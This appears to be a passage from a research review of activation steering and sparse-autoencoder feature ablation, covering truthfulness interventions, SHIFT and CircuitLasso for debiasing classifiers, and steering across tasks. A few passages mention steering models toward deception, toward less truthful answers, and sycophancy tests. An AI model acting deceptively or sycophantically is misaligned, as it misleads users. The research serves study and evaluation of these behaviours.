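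Evasive answers don't fully explain ACT's gain either. If the combined score is again assumed to be the product of the truthful and informative shares, at least 31% of the steered answers must have been both true and informative, compared with at most 24% of the unsteered ones. The gains on other models were smaller in relative terms but still large, from 48.6% to 65.5% on Llama 2 Chat and from 31.2% to 41.7% on Llama 3 8B. However, the entry for a rival method, Mean-Centring, is impossible because its combined score is 31.6% but only 29.0% of its answers were truthful, and a product of two shares can't exceed either of them. ACT's lead over Mean-Centring is therefore uncertain.

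Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, changed how the heads are chosen. They replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, and averaged activations over several tokens at the end of each answer instead of using only the last. Despite the name, the intervention still adds a constant vector, in a single direction, to each chosen head. On Llama 2 7B Chat with a few-shot prompt, multiple-choice accuracy was 33.5% without steering, 36.4% with ITI and 50.2% with the new method.

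That is a large gain on the test where ITI had barely helped LLaMA-7B. Both changes contributed, since accuracy fell to 43.0% without the new probe and to 40.8% without the averaging. But the team chose the number of tokens by comparing TruthfulQA scores across a grid of settings, which may have inflated the result. *Truth Forest* (2023), which fits several perpendicular probes to capture different aspects of truth, reports a rise from 40.8% to 74.5% for Llama 2 7B. Hoscilowicz and colleagues list its multiple-choice accuracy at 39.3%, only 3 points above ITI.

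Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024), in *TruthX*, trained an autoencoder that splits an activation into a meaning part and a truthfulness part, and edited only the truthfulness part. They report an average improvement of 20% on TruthfulQA across 13 models. When Wang, Cao and colleagues tested TruthX on Llama 2 7B Chat, the combined score rose from 44.6% to 49.5%, but multiple-choice accuracy fell from 32.0% to 31.5%. The autoencoder does seem to have found something that the model uses, because in ICTNLP's published examples, editing activations to be less truthful produces fluent answers full of invented alien encounters.

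Wang, Cao and colleagues' method, TruthFlow, computes a new vector for every question. They plotted the individual true-minus-false directions for Llama 2 7B Chat and saw that some pointed against the overall trend. Braun described the same problem with averages for other behaviours. They therefore trained a second network to turn a question's activation into a correction vector. Before adding the vector, they project it onto the 10 to 20 directions that account for most of the variation among the training examples.

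Adapting to the question may not be what makes this method work. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the combined score was 48.0% without steering, 48.2% with question-specific vectors, and 61.2% with both the vectors and the projection. On Gemma 2 9B, the question-specific vectors alone raised the score by 6 points, and the projection added another 9.

### Re-tests on newer chat models

To compare TruthFlow with its rivals, Wang, Cao and colleagues ran ITI on six chat models released in 2023 and 2024. They used half of TruthfulQA for training and the remaining 409 questions for testing, with GPT-4 as the judge. These are the combined scores:

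| Model | No steering (%) | ITI (%) | TruthFlow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 44.6 | 43.1 | 54.9 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 52.8 | 47.4 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 48.0 | 49.3 | 61.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 | 76.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 74.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.3 | 61.5 | 73.4 |

ITI lowered the score on four of the six models. Differences of a point or two mean little with 409 questions, but ITI produced no gains like those on Alpaca and Vicuna. It may not have been tuned well, since people proposing a new method have little reason to tune an old one carefully. Hoscilowicz and colleagues' variant did no better, scoring below the unsteered model on four of the six and dropping to 49.0% on Gemma 2.

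TruthFlow's gains range from 1.3 points on Llama 2 13B Chat to 15 on Gemma 2, and they are smallest on two of the three highest-scoring models among the first four. The pattern is uneven, but a model that already avoids most misconceptions leaves less to correct, as Sun argues. The early gains came from models that started at around 30%, whereas in Sun's tests Llama 3 8B Instruct started at 61% and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct at 76%.

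Sun counted answers that were both true and informative, which avoids the problem with the product. By that count, Llama 3 8B Instruct got 59 of 100 questions right without steering and 56 with ITI at its best setting. The difference is too small to distinguish from noise, since Sun estimates that even the full set of 817 questions can't reliably detect an effect smaller than 4.8 points. Sun also tried only strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, while Li and colleagues used 15. The result is therefore weak evidence that ITI does harm, but better evidence that it brings no large gain at low strength on an instruction-tuned model.

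ITI may perform poorly because it steers every answer with the same strength. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) argues that this turns some correct answers into wrong ones, and proposes a method that steers only when a probe detects a problem with the answer. If this is right, the harm should grow as models improve, because more of their answers are correct to begin with.

Newer methods do report gains on Llama 3 8B. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses control theory to choose how to steer the model, and raised the combined score by about 17%. Over 96% of answers were still informative, so evasion can't account for much of the gain. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which turns steering vectors into edits of individual model components, reports more truthfulness than three rival methods at the same level of general capability, on Llama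 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. It measures truthfulness by whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one, so the result may not hold for written answers.

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also reports improvements on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with little change in general capability. But it used only 81 TruthfulQA questions, split between building the vectors and testing them. Even if all 81 had been test questions, a score near 50% would have had a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

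### Is there a general direction for truth?

If ITI had found a direction for truth, and not just for avoiding misconceptions, the same vectors should help on other kinds of question. Li and colleagues took the directions they had learned from TruthfulQA and applied them to LLaMA-7B on three other benchmarks. Natural Questions consists of real Google queries and TriviaQA of trivia questions, and the third benchmark was MMLU. For the first two, GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer to each question, and the test was whether the model found the true one more probable. Accuracy rose on all three:

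| Benchmark | Without ITI (%) | With ITI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6 | 51.3 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| MMLU | 35.71 | 40.16 |

The MMLU result is the most striking, because exam questions on law or chemistry have little to do with superstitions and urban legends. A constant vector can hardly contain the answers, so any gain on MMLU would have to come from the model making better use of knowledge it already had. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that steering Llama 3.1 8B could match prompting for personality traits but fell far behind when the behaviour required outside knowledge.

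Later attempts to reproduce the transfer found less of it. When Hoscilowicz and colleagues applied ITI to Llama 2 7B, MMLU accuracy only rose from 38.48% to 38.55%, possibly because their intervention was very weak on that benchmark, with a KL divergence of 0.04. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points on ARC and rose by 3.2 on OpenBookQA, both sets of science questions. ACT, a related method, raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy by 1.9 points on both Natural Questions and MMLU, which gives the original finding some support, though these gains were less than half as large as the original ones.

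The results are worse for written answers. Wang, Cao and colleagues applied TruthfulQA vectors to Llama 3 8B Instruct and had it answer freely instead of choosing between options. With ITI, the combined score fell from 50.4% to 38.1% on Natural Questions, from 55.4% to 46.9% on TriviaQA, and from 33.9% to 16.1% on HaluEval, a benchmark of questions that invite made-up answers. TruthFlow barely changed the scores on these benchmarks, raising them by 0.01, 0.85 and 1.06 points. The team calls these gains significant, but they are much smaller than the 13 points that TruthFlow gained on TruthfulQA with the same model.

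The two sets of transfer results don't strictly conflict, because the model, the answer format and the judge all differ. But a chatbot's accuracy depends on its written answers, and in that format the benefit has so far been mostly limited to TruthfulQA.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained linear probes on several question-answering datasets and found that a probe that worked on one usually failed on the others. The directions for different tasks were close to perpendicular, so steering a model along one would have little effect along another. This would explain why a vector can correct a model's misconceptions without affecting its answers to trivia questions.

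Probes can also fail to transfer because they read from the wrong layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on the same statements with a "not" added. Probes from layers 4 to 10 classified almost all of the original statements correctly and almost all of the negated ones incorrectly. Early layers apparently track something like whether the words belong together, which matches truth only when the statement isn't negated. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem. ITI picks heads by probe accuracy on TruthfulQA alone, so nothing prevents it from selecting heads that track a similar correlate of truth.

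The choice of model may also matter. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests the hypothesis that failures on negated statements depend more on the language model than on the type of probe by comparing Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. If more capable models have more consistent truth directions, results on LLaMA-7B would understate what steering could do today, but the re-tests of ITI on newer models show no evidence of this.

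*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) may reconcile these findings. It tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data, but some failed badly elsewhere, and one trained on a particular form of lying scored about 0.28 on other types of truth. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each. So a general direction exists in that model, but training on a single kind of falsehood may miss it. ITI learned from a benchmark made up largely of misconceptions, which is close to the worst case. Building the vectors from many kinds of falsehood would test the idea more fairly, provided that the test includes written answers, because a direction that detects falsehoods well may still do little when added to the activations.

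## Removing spurious features from classifiers

Much of the uncertainty about truthfulness comes from grading written answers. Classifiers are easier to grade because they choose from a fixed set of labels, and researchers can build test data in which a misleading cue no longer predicts the correct label.

The best-known method for removing such cues is SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks and colleagues introduced along with their sparse feature circuits. A person reads descriptions of the features that a classifier relies on and deletes those unrelated to the task. The idea came from work by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They identified what individual attention heads do and ablated the unwanted ones, such as heads that led CLIP to classify birds by the landscape behind them. SHIFT applies the same approach to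 language models using SAE features, which are much finer units than heads.

### How SHIFT finds and removes features

SHIFT needs a classifier built on a language model, usually a linear layer that reads the model's activations, and SAEs for many of the model's components. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's loss on its training data, and keep the features with large effects.
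2. Have a person inspect each of those features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Zero-ablate the irrelevant ones.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear layer on the same training data with the ablation in place.

The first step uses a quantity called the indirect effect. Let m be the classifier's loss on one text, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The indirect effect of a feature with coefficient f is

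IE = (m when f is set to 0) − (m as normal)

If this is positive, removing the feature makes the classifier worse, so the classifier was relying on it. An exact calculation needs a separate run of the model for every feature, and each of the dictionaries for Pythia-70M, the smaller of the two test models, has 32,768 of them. A gradient gives an estimate for many features at once:

IE ≈ −f × (slope of m with respect to f)

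Suppose f is 2 and the slope is −0.3, meaning the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit increase in f. Removing the feature would then raise the loss by an estimated 0.6.

This estimate assumes that the slope is constant between the feature's current value and zero. If the feature's influence has levelled off at its current value, the slope there may be close to zero even though deleting the feature would have a large effect. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slope at ten points between the current value and zero, a technique called integrated gradients. They found that the simpler estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, which mostly process individual words. For each text, they added up a feature's effects at all token positions, then averaged these totals over texts.

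The selected features and the connections between them form a sparse feature circuit. Before editing any classifiers, Marks and colleagues tested such circuits on grammar, for example on whether a model continues "The girls that the teacher sees" with "has" or "have". They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

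Here m measures the model's preference for the right verb, M is the whole model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with everything averaged out. In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, but it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B, the numbers were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons.

These comparisons make SAEs look somewhat better than they are, because some of the nodes were whole SAE error terms. An error term has as many dimensions as the activation, and removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted both models. Even with every error term left in place, ablating just a few nodes from a circuit destroyed a model's ability to choose the right verb, a result more relevant to SHIFT. The same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

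### The Bias in Bios test

Bias in Bios is a dataset of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. They tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Profession and gender each predict the training labels perfectly, so the labels don't indicate which one the classifier should learn. In SHIFT, a person who reads the features supplies that information.

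The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit. They judged each feature by looking at the passages that activated it most and the tokens it made more likely. One feature they removed promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.

The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so 50% means the classifier ignores gender.

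| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 87.4 | 81.9 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 82.3 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 89.0 | 92.9 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
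| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 62.9 | 56.7 | 54.3 | 53.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 41.5 | 5.6 | 73.2 | 84.3 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 67.7 | 86.7 | 60.1 | 50.1 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 91.9 | 93.1 | 49.4 | 50.6 |

The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data with correct profession labels. SHIFT with retraining used no such data but matched the oracle's overall accuracy on both models. Its worst-group accuracy was within 3 points of the oracle's on Pythia and almost equal to it on Gemma. Ablating the same number of random features had no effect, so the choice of features matters.

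The feature skyline replaces the person with labels. It ablates the 55 or 43 circuit features that contribute most to gender accuracy on the balanced set. On Pythia, the human choices matched its overall accuracy and did 13 points better on the worst group. On Gemma, they did about 5 points worse overall and 7 points worse on the worst group. (The skyline can lose to a person because it picks features one at a time by their estimated effect, and the best set to remove together may be different.)

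The neuron skyline applies the same procedure to neurons, and Marks and colleagues take its poor results as evidence that SAE features are better units to edit. Their explanation is that the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help to predict profession. But they ablated only as many neurons as features, even though in their own grammar experiments it took many more neurons than features to account for the same amount of computation. On Gemma, gender accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.3% after the neuron ablation, so 43 neurons were evidently too few to remove the cue, and a fairer comparison would vary the number of neurons.

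Marks and colleagues tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. This failure supports SAEs more directly than the skyline does, since SHIFT needs units that a person can interpret.

Concept bottleneck probing is a stronger baseline. It scores each text by how closely the model's representation of it matches each of a list of concept vectors, then trains a classifier on those scores alone. Like SHIFT, it doesn't need balanced labels. SHIFT with retraining was 21 percentage points more accurate on the worst-performing group for Pythia, but only 6 points more accurate for Gemma.

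### What ablation costs

Without retraining, SHIFT removed Gemma's reliance on gender but left its profession accuracy at 76.0%, well below the 88.5% of the much smaller Pythia. The Gemma classifier had relied almost exclusively on gender, so deleting 43 of its 46 most influential features left it little information for predicting profession.

The accuracies reported after ablation, 76.0% for profession and 51.5% for gender, also show roughly where the errors were. On female professors and male nurses, profession accuracy averaged 50 + 76.0 − 51.5, or 74.5%, because a right answer about profession in these groups is always a wrong one about gender. Male professors and female nurses averaged 77.5%. The worst group scored 50%. It can't have been male professors or female nurses, because the other group in that pair would have needed more than 100%. It was therefore either female professors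 or male nurses, and the other of those two scored about 99%.

Accuracy of 99% on one group and 50% on the other suggests that the classifier had started to favour one profession regardless of gender. Zero ablation can easily cause this. If the deleted features raised the classifier's output on average, deleting them lowers every output, and the old threshold no longer fits. Retraining can fix a bad threshold, which may be why it recovered 19 points so easily. Mean ablation could test this explanation, since it preserves each feature's average contribution.

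Accuracy on data like the training set is a separate cost. It is the average over male professors and female nurses, which works out as profession accuracy plus gender accuracy minus 50:

| Classifier | Pythia-70M (%) | Gemma-2-2B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| SHIFT | 92.5 | 77.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.1 | 97.4 |
| Oracle | 92.4 | 95.6 |

(These derived values could be off by a few tenths of a point, because the formula assumes that the test groups are exactly equal in size.)

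If the classifier were used only on male professors and female nurses, SHIFT would make it perform worse, by about 4 points on Pythia and 2 on Gemma even after retraining. The oracle shows a similar loss. Any classifier that ignores an informative cue will do worse on data where the cue still works, and whether that counts as damage depends on what the classifier is for. A hospital would probably accept slightly worse performance on familiar data in exchange for a diagnostic model that keeps working on another hospital's scans.

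Degraded text is a concern when steering a language model, but it hardly matters when ablating features for a classifier, because the edited model only supplies activations and doesn't generate text.

### A test that word deletion can pass

Gender is an unusually easy cue to find in a biography because a few common words reveal it. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the test is too simple to show SAEs are useful. It splits the 55 features that Marks and colleagues ablated in Pythia into 10 from the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up its vector for each token, and 45 from the rest of the model.

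| Intervention on Pythia-70M, without retraining | Profession accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate all 55 features | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Ablate only the 10 embedding features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Ablate only the 45 other features | 84 | 58.5 |

The 10 embedding features accounted for most of the gain. Features at the embedding layer can represent little more than which word is present, so the classifier's bias came largely from words like "she".

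The post also reports an experiment without an SAE. The experimenters deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies, then trained a classifier on Pythia's layer 1 with the usual biased labels. It reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

That comparison slightly favors word deletion, because SHIFT's classifier read layer 4, where word deletion reached only 86.5%. This may be because the model's later layers infer gender from the remaining words, such as first names. SHIFT therefore did better at the layer where both methods were tried, but someone who cared only about the result would use word deletion on layer 1.

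The post concludes only that Bias in Bios is a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. Researchers would still have to show that SHIFT is more useful than simpler methods such as word deletion and linear probes, for example on a task that depends on more than individual words. One such task might be to stop a classifier from confusing correct answers with flattering ones, since flattery has no fixed vocabulary. The post suggests trying SHIFT on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, to see whether ablating irrelevant features leads to less sycophantic chatbots. According to the post, there were no known attempts at this.

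A second weakness of the test is that the judges knew the misleading cue in advance, although Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that doesn't require this. They inspected the features themselves, after building a dataset in which the cue was gender. They give a more realistic example in which the inputs for different classes come from different sources, as when most scans of sick patients come from one hospital. The features that reveal the source might then represent scanner settings or formatting habits, which a judge might not recognise as irrelevant. They also acknowledge that annotators may label the same feature differently.

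The test also barely requires judges to tell relevant features from spurious ones. On Gemma, the judges kept only 3 of 46 features, so deleting the whole circuit without inspecting it would have been almost the same edit. Measuring how much inspection adds would require a cue that is only partly confounded with the label, so that the circuit contains many relevant and many spurious features.

### Automated judges and better dictionaries

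*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge which features were related to a concept, because a person can review 50 features but not 50,000. For each feature, the model was given five passages that strongly activated the feature and the five tokens the feature promoted most. It then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to each concept, such as gender or profession. The team refined the model's instructions using 60 examples they had labelled by hand.

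Agreement between the model and the human labels was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The model often missed real connections between a feature and a concept. That is the dangerous kind of mistake for SHIFT, which deletes a profession feature if the model judges it unrelated to profession. Like the human judges, the model also had the advantage of being told which concepts to look for.

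Karvonen and colleagues wanted to compare SAEs rather than fix classifiers, and turned SHIFT into a score:

S = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_oracle − A_original)

Each A is an accuracy on balanced data, so S is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves. For SHIFT on Pythia, S would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, and for Gemma without retraining it would be only 0.30. S can be high even when accuracy on one group is poor. The feature skyline on Pythia also gets 0.86, though its worst-group accuracy is 13 points lower than SHIFT's.

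They ran the test on Amazon product reviews as well as on biographies. Each review has a star rating and a product category, so a classifier trained to predict one can end up relying on the other. SAEs improved the biased classifiers in both models and across the datasets. With newer types of SAE, a dictionary at a single layer gave good results, whereas Marks and colleagues had used dictionaries throughout the model. In Gemma-2-2B, the best dictionaries had between 20 and 100 features active on a typical token.

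Two of their findings fit the suspicion that these tests are easy. SAEs' scores with the judge correlated at 0.81 with their scores without it, so the judge had a limited effect on how the SAEs ranked. SAEs also reached 85% of their final score after the first 10% of training, which might mean that the task depends mostly on common, simple features that an SAE learns early.

A related metric, targeted probe perturbation, does not require a misleading cue. Experimenters train one probe for each of several classes, ablate the features most important to one probe, and compare how much accuracy that probe and the others lose. If the nurse probe fell from 95% to 60% while the others fell only to 93%, the SAE would have separated nurses well from the other classes. The metric works with almost any labelled text, but it measures how selective the ablation is, not whether a classifier improves.

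Better SAEs should make ablation more precise. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) fine-tuned general-purpose SAEs on 8 million tokens of text similar to five biographies, retrieved from a large corpus. Replacing the general-purpose SAEs with the fine-tuned ones in Pythia raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points. However, they used labelled balanced data instead of human judgement to choose which features to ablate and how many. The result shows that specialised SAEs isolate gender better, but not that a person without labels would find the right features.

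In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined several SAEs, because SAEs trained from different random starting points learn partly different features. One of their methods averages the SAEs' reconstructions, and the other trains each new SAE on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. They report that ensembles removed spurious correlations better than a single SAE did.

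Averaging SAEs makes it harder to remove a cue by picking features by hand, because more than one SAE may have a feature for it. Gadgil and colleagues prove that an ensemble is equivalent to one large dictionary containing all the features, with each coefficient scaled down by its SAE's weight. If two averaged SAEs each have a feature for female pronouns, each feature contributes half its usual amount, so ablating only one leaves half of the cue in place. Training each new SAE on the error left by the previous ones is meant to reduce this duplication. It also shrinks the remaining error, which can contain part of a cue that ablating features doesn't remove.

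Some evidence comes from outside Bias in Bios and Amazon reviews. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) ablated SAE features in Gemma-2-9B to reduce demographic stereotypes, and checked whether the model could still recognise demographic groups. Ablating features chosen by their estimated causal effect reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without lowering accuracy at recognising names. For bias about education, features chosen by correlation worked better. The name-recognition result is encouraging about side effects, but because the better selection method depends on the bias, choosing one requires a way to measure that bias.

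### CircuitLasso

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replaced SHIFT's gradient calculations with a regression. Their method, CircuitLasso, takes the SAE features at a single layer, averages each one over the tokens of a biography, and fits weights A that minimise

prediction loss + λ × (sum of the absolute values of A)

The second term, a lasso penalty, pushes the weights of unhelpful features to or near zero. A person then looks through the features with the largest weights and sets the gender-related ones to zero. The method needs only forward passes through the language model, not backpropagation.

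| Model | Features, SHIFT | Features, CircuitLasso | Seconds, SHIFT | Seconds, CircuitLasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 49 | 41 | 257.6 | 36.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65 | 55 | 371.2 | 47.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71 | 59 | 908.4 | 107.4 |

CircuitLasso selected about a sixth fewer features and ran seven to eight times faster. But these times exclude manual inspection, which probably takes longer than the computation. If a person spends a minute on each feature, SHIFT takes about 86 minutes in total and CircuitLasso about 61 on the 9-billion-parameter model.

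CircuitLasso and SHIFT were about equally accurate on Gemma-2-9B with retraining. CircuitLasso got 96.9% overall and 91.5% on the worst group, and SHIFT got 96.0% and 90.3%. Yin and colleagues don't claim that better circuits explain the small difference. On Gemma-2-2B, their own run of SHIFT raised worst-group accuracy from 4.1% to 43.7% without retraining and to 92.4% with it. Marks and colleagues had reached 50.0% and 92.9%, so the finding that SHIFT needs retraining on this model seems reproducible.

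SHIFT changes activations inside the language model, which later layers then process, whereas CircuitLasso only zeroes some of the SAE features that a linear classifier takes as input. CircuitLasso's success shows that a person can use SAE features to choose inputs for a classifier, but it is not further evidence that ablation inside a network works.

SHIFT and CircuitLasso compare less favourably with simpler baselines. On the two Gemma models, concept bottleneck probing beat both by a wide margin before retraining. With retraining, SHIFT's lead on the worst group was smaller on Gemma-2-2B than on Pythia, and on Gemma-2-9B it fell 1 point behind concept bottleneck probing. A sparse probe on SAE features scored 95.0% overall and 91.0% on the worst group with the largest model. All of these results are close to that model's oracle scores of 95.7% and 90.5%, so the test can no longer distinguish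 between good methods at that size.

### Labels and linear probes as alternatives

Most existing methods for removing a misleading cue need labelled examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. Some give these examples more weight in training, some optimise worst-group accuracy directly, and some find the direction that encodes the cue and erase it. Anyone with enough of these examples can just train on them, as the oracle does. On Pythia, the oracle's accuracy was 3 points higher than retrained SHIFT's on the worst group and the same overall. SHIFT therefore has an advantage only when such labels are missing or nobody knows which ones to collect.

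Labels for the cue alone may be easier to get. A researcher who suspects that a classifier uses gender could train a linear probe for gender on unrelated text with both men and women in every role, then project out the probe's direction. This would require neither an SAE nor biographies of male nurses. However, the researcher has to suspect gender first, and reading the SAE's features is meant to avoid that requirement. Still, as long as researchers test SHIFT on cues they already know about, a probe for the known cue is a fair baseline.

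Two teams reported disappointing results from probes built on SAE features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), compared these probes with ordinary methods on 113 classification datasets, including tests with scarce data, noisy labels and shifts between training and test data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard probes did not consistently improve results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Plain linear probes did better than SAE probes on prompts unlike those in training, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

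These findings don't contradict the SHIFT results, because probing and ablation use an SAE differently. A probe trained on SAE features can't use the information in the SAE's error term, which is available to a probe trained on raw activations. With good labels, the SAE can therefore help only by making the right answer easier to find, and ordinary training already finds it well. On the biased biographies, however, better training doesn't help, because a perfect gender detector and a perfect profession detector fit the labels equally well. The SAE helps there by splitting the classifier's evidence into features that a person can identify and remove.

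Kantamneni and colleagues' results weaken one part of the case for SHIFT. They also used SAE features to look for spurious correlations in datasets, where human-readable features should be most useful, and found that simple methods without SAEs did about as well. An SAE may still be worth using for a cue that nobody suspects and no word list captures, but nearly all the classifier experiments so far have used cues that the experimenters chose themselves.

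## Experiments on reasoning, instruction following and behaviour

The experiments described so far each had a narrow target, such as truthful answers or a classifier that ignores gender. In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) applied one steering method to 18 multiple-choice tasks on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering raised accuracy on tasks about social bias, morality and alignment, but did not reliably help with science questions or logic puzzles.

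One explanation, the elicitation hypothesis, is that steering brings out abilities a model already has but can't add knowledge it lacks. A similar idea motivated inference-time intervention.

### One recipe for 18 tasks

CAA starts from pairs of prompts that somebody has prepared for a particular behaviour. Painless activation steering (PAS) needs only questions with known answers. The model answers the training questions, a script sorts them into right and wrong, and the steering vector is the mean activation at the last token of one set of prompts minus the mean for another set. Suppose a model correctly picks copper as a conductor of electricity but picks Sydney as the capital of Australia. The three versions of PAS would then use these prompts:

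| Version | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Full questions | Copper question with all its options | Australia question with all its options |
| Own answers | Copper question with "copper" | Australia question with "Sydney" |
| Wrong only | Australia question with "Canberra" | Australia question with "Sydney" |

In the wrong-only version, both sets contain the same questions, so everything but the answer cancels out, as in CAA. The other two vectors also capture the differences between questions that are easy for the model and those that are hard.

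Cui and Chen chose the layer and strength on validation data and ran each test with 15 random seeds. They report gains of 10.1% on bias, 5.2% on morality and 34.8% on alignment. Averaging their results for individual tasks confirms that these are percentage points. With the wrong-only version, for instance, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct went from 63% to 80% on questions about disability. In the abstract, they credit all three gains to the versions that use the model's own answers, but 34.8 matches the full-question version. The other two gained about 27 and 25 points on alignment.

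The alignment figure is also less impressive than it looks. It averages TruthfulQA with a test of sycophancy, and in the paper's example from that test, the user introduces herself as a liberal politician and asks how much more needs to be done for equal rights. The answer key gives "Nothing at all" as correct. A model therefore gets credit for contradicting the user, not for ignoring her politics. On a balanced set of such questions, a model that paid no attention to the user would score about 50%. The steered models reached 100%, which, if the scoring is the same throughout, means that they disagreed with every user. (Adding the reported gains to the reported starting accuracies gives 103–106%, so some of these figures must be slightly off.)

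The vectors for sycophancy and TruthfulQA also lowered MMLU accuracy the most, by an average of 21 and 13 points respectively. Most of the bias vectors lowered it by 3 points or less.

The gains on bias look sounder. Each question tells a story about two people and asks, for example, which of them is good at math. The right choice is that nobody can tell, unless the story contains the answer. When Cui and Chen removed the options and had GPT-4o grade free-form answers from two of the models, the wrong-only version still gained about 10 points on average across eight kinds of bias, but only 3 on TruthfulQA. They report only overall accuracy, so the bias result could come from fewer stereotyped guesses, closer reading of the stories, or both.

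On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, two on science and one on LSAT logic puzzles, steering changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a Mistral-based model by between −1 and +3 points. The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved on all three tests, by 2.6 to 7.2 points. Without steering, it scored 63% on one of the science tests, compared with 86% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Since both models derive from Llama 3.1 8B, the DeepSeek model probably had some ability that its unsteered score didn't reflect, perhaps because it had been trained to reason at length rather than answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. This exception to the general pattern therefore fits the elicitation hypothesis quite well.

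### Traits, roles and instructions

Bas and Novak tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could keep up a behaviour while writing, which multiple-choice tests don't measure. For each of 50 behaviours, they built a steering vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. They had GPT-4.1 rate from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, and compared steering with a short prompt telling the same model which role to play.

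| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't inject knowledge. Their results on public figures don't quite show the claim about knowledge. The prompt is only a role description, so most of what the prompted model writes about Curie's life must come from its own weights. Adding a constant vector therefore failed to bring out knowledge the model already had.

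The ranking of the other categories is less certain. In a separate experiment that tested many steering strengths, stock characters and style cues reached the highest scores, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. Public figures again came last. The high scores for personality are also weak evidence of usefulness, because a model can sound very extraverted without answering the question. Steering cut the average relevance of answers to 44 out of 100, compared with about 80 with prompting.

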